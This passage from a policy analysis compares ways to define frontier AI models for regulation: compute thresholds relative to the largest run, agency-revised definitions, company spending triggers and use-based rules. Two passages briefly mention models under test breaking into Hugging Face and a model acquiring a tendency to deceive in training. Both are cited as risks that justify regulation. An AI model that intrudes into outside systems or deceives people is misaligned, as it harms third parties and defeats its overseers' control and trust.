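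The relative count stays steady partly because of how the forecasters built their forecast. In 2023, about 90% of the training compute in their data went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and they assumed that later years would be similar. If the largest run uses a tenth of all training compute in a year, the models within a factor of ten of it share nine times as much compute as that run, whether it took 10^26 operations or 10^28. The number of such models therefore stays roughly constant unless companies start to divide their compute differently.

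An example shows the main weakness. Take the largest run known in July 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and a law that covers any model trained with more than a tenth of the largest run:

threshold = largest run / 10 = 5 × 10^25

If somebody then trains a model with ten times as much compute (5 × 10^27 operations), the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Model | Training compute | Before the new run | After the new run |
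|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Exempt |
| Later, more efficient model with the same abilities | 4.5 × 10^25 | Not yet built | Exempt |
| The new largest model | 5 × 10^27 | Not yet built | Covered |

The older model is as capable as before, even though its developer no longer has any duties under the law because of another company's training run. For example, if the model could help an amateur make a pathogen when the law covered it, it still can.

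If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold in about 17 months. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 4.4 over the same period, so a later developer could match the older model with 4.5 × 10^25 operations, less than a tenth of the new threshold. As methods improve, a relative threshold therefore becomes too lax faster than a fixed one, because it also rises.

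A legislature could keep a model covered until a regulator had cleared it. But if 15 models became covered each year and none were cleared, about 60 would be covered after four years, not far below the 81 that Kumar and Manning expect above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. How much this rule reduced the number of covered models would therefore depend on how quickly the regulator cleared old ones.

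The threshold would also be hard to apply because companies seldom disclose how much compute their largest runs use. It would be 5 × 10^25 operations based on public estimates but 10^26 based on Sacks's figure for the leading models, so a developer planning a run of 7 × 10^25 couldn't tell whether the law would apply. A regulator would have to collect the figures confidentially and announce one threshold for the coming year.

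The largest training run may not produce the best model. If a company used 10^28 operations to train a model that failed, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and might exempt every useful model on the market. Hooker's idea of combining compute with other measures would guard against this, but a regulator would then have to justify the weight given to each measure as well as the cutoff.

### Asking an agency to keep the definition current

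Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk. The center would consult the industry and update the definition regularly. She thinks laws on privacy and discrimination should remain separate.

In principle this answers all four complaints, since officials could tie the definition to danger, add capable small models, drop harmless large ones and revise it as the technology changed. But it depends on the same tests, with the same problems of timing and reliability, and on officials acting quickly. The European Commission hadn't used its power to revise the 10^25 figure by the summer of 2026, and the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank were too slow to use their powers.

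Congress could reduce the risk of delay by setting a deadline for each revision, which Biden's order failed to do when it gave the Commerce Department a similar task. Congress would also have to define the agency's powers carefully. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points to two changes in how American courts treat agencies. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, as they did under the Chevron doctrine. They also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. An agency that extended the definition to hundreds of new companies would probably be sued, and would have a much stronger defense if the statute explicitly allowed the change.

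### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of classifying models. In their sample wording, a law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose a different sum, or count only spending on computing. The research has to aim at general models with reasoning comparable to a typical person's, so a company that spent $2 billion on drug-design tools would not be covered.

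They compare AI developers with banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's failure in one process can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks, because many of the dangers don't come from the properties of a single large model:

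- A foreign government might steal a valuable training method that the company had failed to protect.
- Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as a large one, although each took little compute to train.
- A company might have one model that is good at carrying out complex tasks and a weaker one that knows a lot about pathogens, and the combination could be riskier than either alone.

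A company-based law would also avoid some of the disputes over what counts as a covered model. Under a training-compute threshold, it can be unclear whether a much more efficient model designed by a covered model is also covered, or when training ends for a model that keeps learning while people use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such questions to multiply and states to answer them differently. Under their approach, a company would report at regular intervals on all its models and systems, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model.

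A spending trigger would also have covered OpenAI at the time of the Hugging Face intrusion, even if its models had taken little compute to train. But the law would still have needed a broader definition of an incident.

A spending threshold should also go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. OpenAI's research computing budget grew 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would take about four years to grow tenfold, compared with about 17 months for the compute used in the largest training run. One company's budget over one year is weak evidence, but it fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

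Spending, though, is an even less direct measure of danger than compute. Critics complained that the 10^26 threshold measures cost, and a $1 billion trigger does so explicitly. A company that spent that much and still had mediocre models would have the same duties as the leader. Few companies would be in this position, however, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

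The more serious weakness is that a spending trigger misses small companies with dangerous models. Suppose a firm spends $20 million a year, a fiftieth of the trigger, and releases an open model that gives amateurs real help with biological weapons. The firm would have no duties, however clear the danger was. The EU could designate that model as posing systemic risk, but a law based only on spending gives regulators no equivalent power.

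Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier. If only a few smaller firms had such systems, a second company-based law might cover them. If the systems were widespread, governments might have to restrict who could own or use them, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They put more hope in making hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack. Their case for regulating the biggest companies still holds, because those companies would produce risks of their own, but their proposal does not address the complaint that worried Newsom in 2024.

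A company could also try to evade the trigger by splitting itself into several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already deal with this in banking and labour law, and that a split would be obvious among so few companies. It may be harder to stop a company from recording AI research as ordinary product development.

They also mention a hybrid, in which a developer that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations takes on duties for the whole company. This could resolve part of the dispute over Anthropic's models. If at least one Claude model was above 10^26, the hybrid would bring the others under the law without lowering the threshold for anyone else. Legislators can also scale the duties to the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would set tiers of requirements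 by developer size, so crossing any one threshold would change a developer's duties less.

### Rules on use

Rules on use apply to what people do with a model, regardless of how a developer built it. Maldonado cites Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decision-making as examples. Such laws suit problems like discrimination and the misuse of personal data, which can arise with a model of any size.

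They can also cover many harmless activities. House Bill 1709, which the Texas legislature considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, banking, healthcare and other services. Its broad definition of a decision included small steps leading up to the final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Using a chatbot to draft the job description might also have required one. On this reading, the bill would have been far more over-inclusive than any compute threshold, because it would have applied to ordinary businesses across the economy.

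It would still have missed most of the dangers that frontier laws are meant to address. If a model acquired a tendency to deceive in training, a customer can't detect it and may be the person deceived. Models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face before they had any customers. Rules on use also require legislators to foresee how people will use general-purpose models, which becomes harder as the models learn to do more. A rule on misuse can punish somebody who builds a weapon with a model's help, but building the weapon was already illegal.

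### How the options compare

Outsiders could check training compute more easily than most of the alternatives, but so far governments have mainly relied on the figures companies report. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* both count ease of verification among compute's advantages. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing system has an independent technical way to confirm developers' figures or to detect runs they don't disclose.

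Developers can apply thresholds based on compute or company spending before training, but these track danger only loosely. Capability tests track it better but come later and cost more. The ratings here are rough judgements, and a well-drafted law could improve on several of them.

| Option | Known in advance? | Cheap to apply? | Checkable by outsiders? | Tracks danger? | Stays current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
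| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Partly | Loosely | No |
| Fraction of the largest run | Only if a regulator announces it | Yes | Partly; companies hide their largest runs | Loosely; drops older models that are still dangerous | Yes, for the frontier only |
| Capability tests | No | No | Only with access to the model and the tests | Fairly well, for the abilities tested | Only with new tests |
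| Benchmark index | No | Fairly | Yes, for released models | Loosely; measures general ability | Only with new benchmarks |
| Definition revised by an agency | Depends on the definition | No | Only if the agency publishes it | Potentially well | Only if the agency acts promptly |
| Company research spending | Yes | Yes | Partly, through accounts | Loosely; misses small firms | For several years |
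| Rules on use | Yes, for uses the law names | No; covers many users | Partly | Well for discrimination, poorly for harm during development | Only for uses legislators foresaw |
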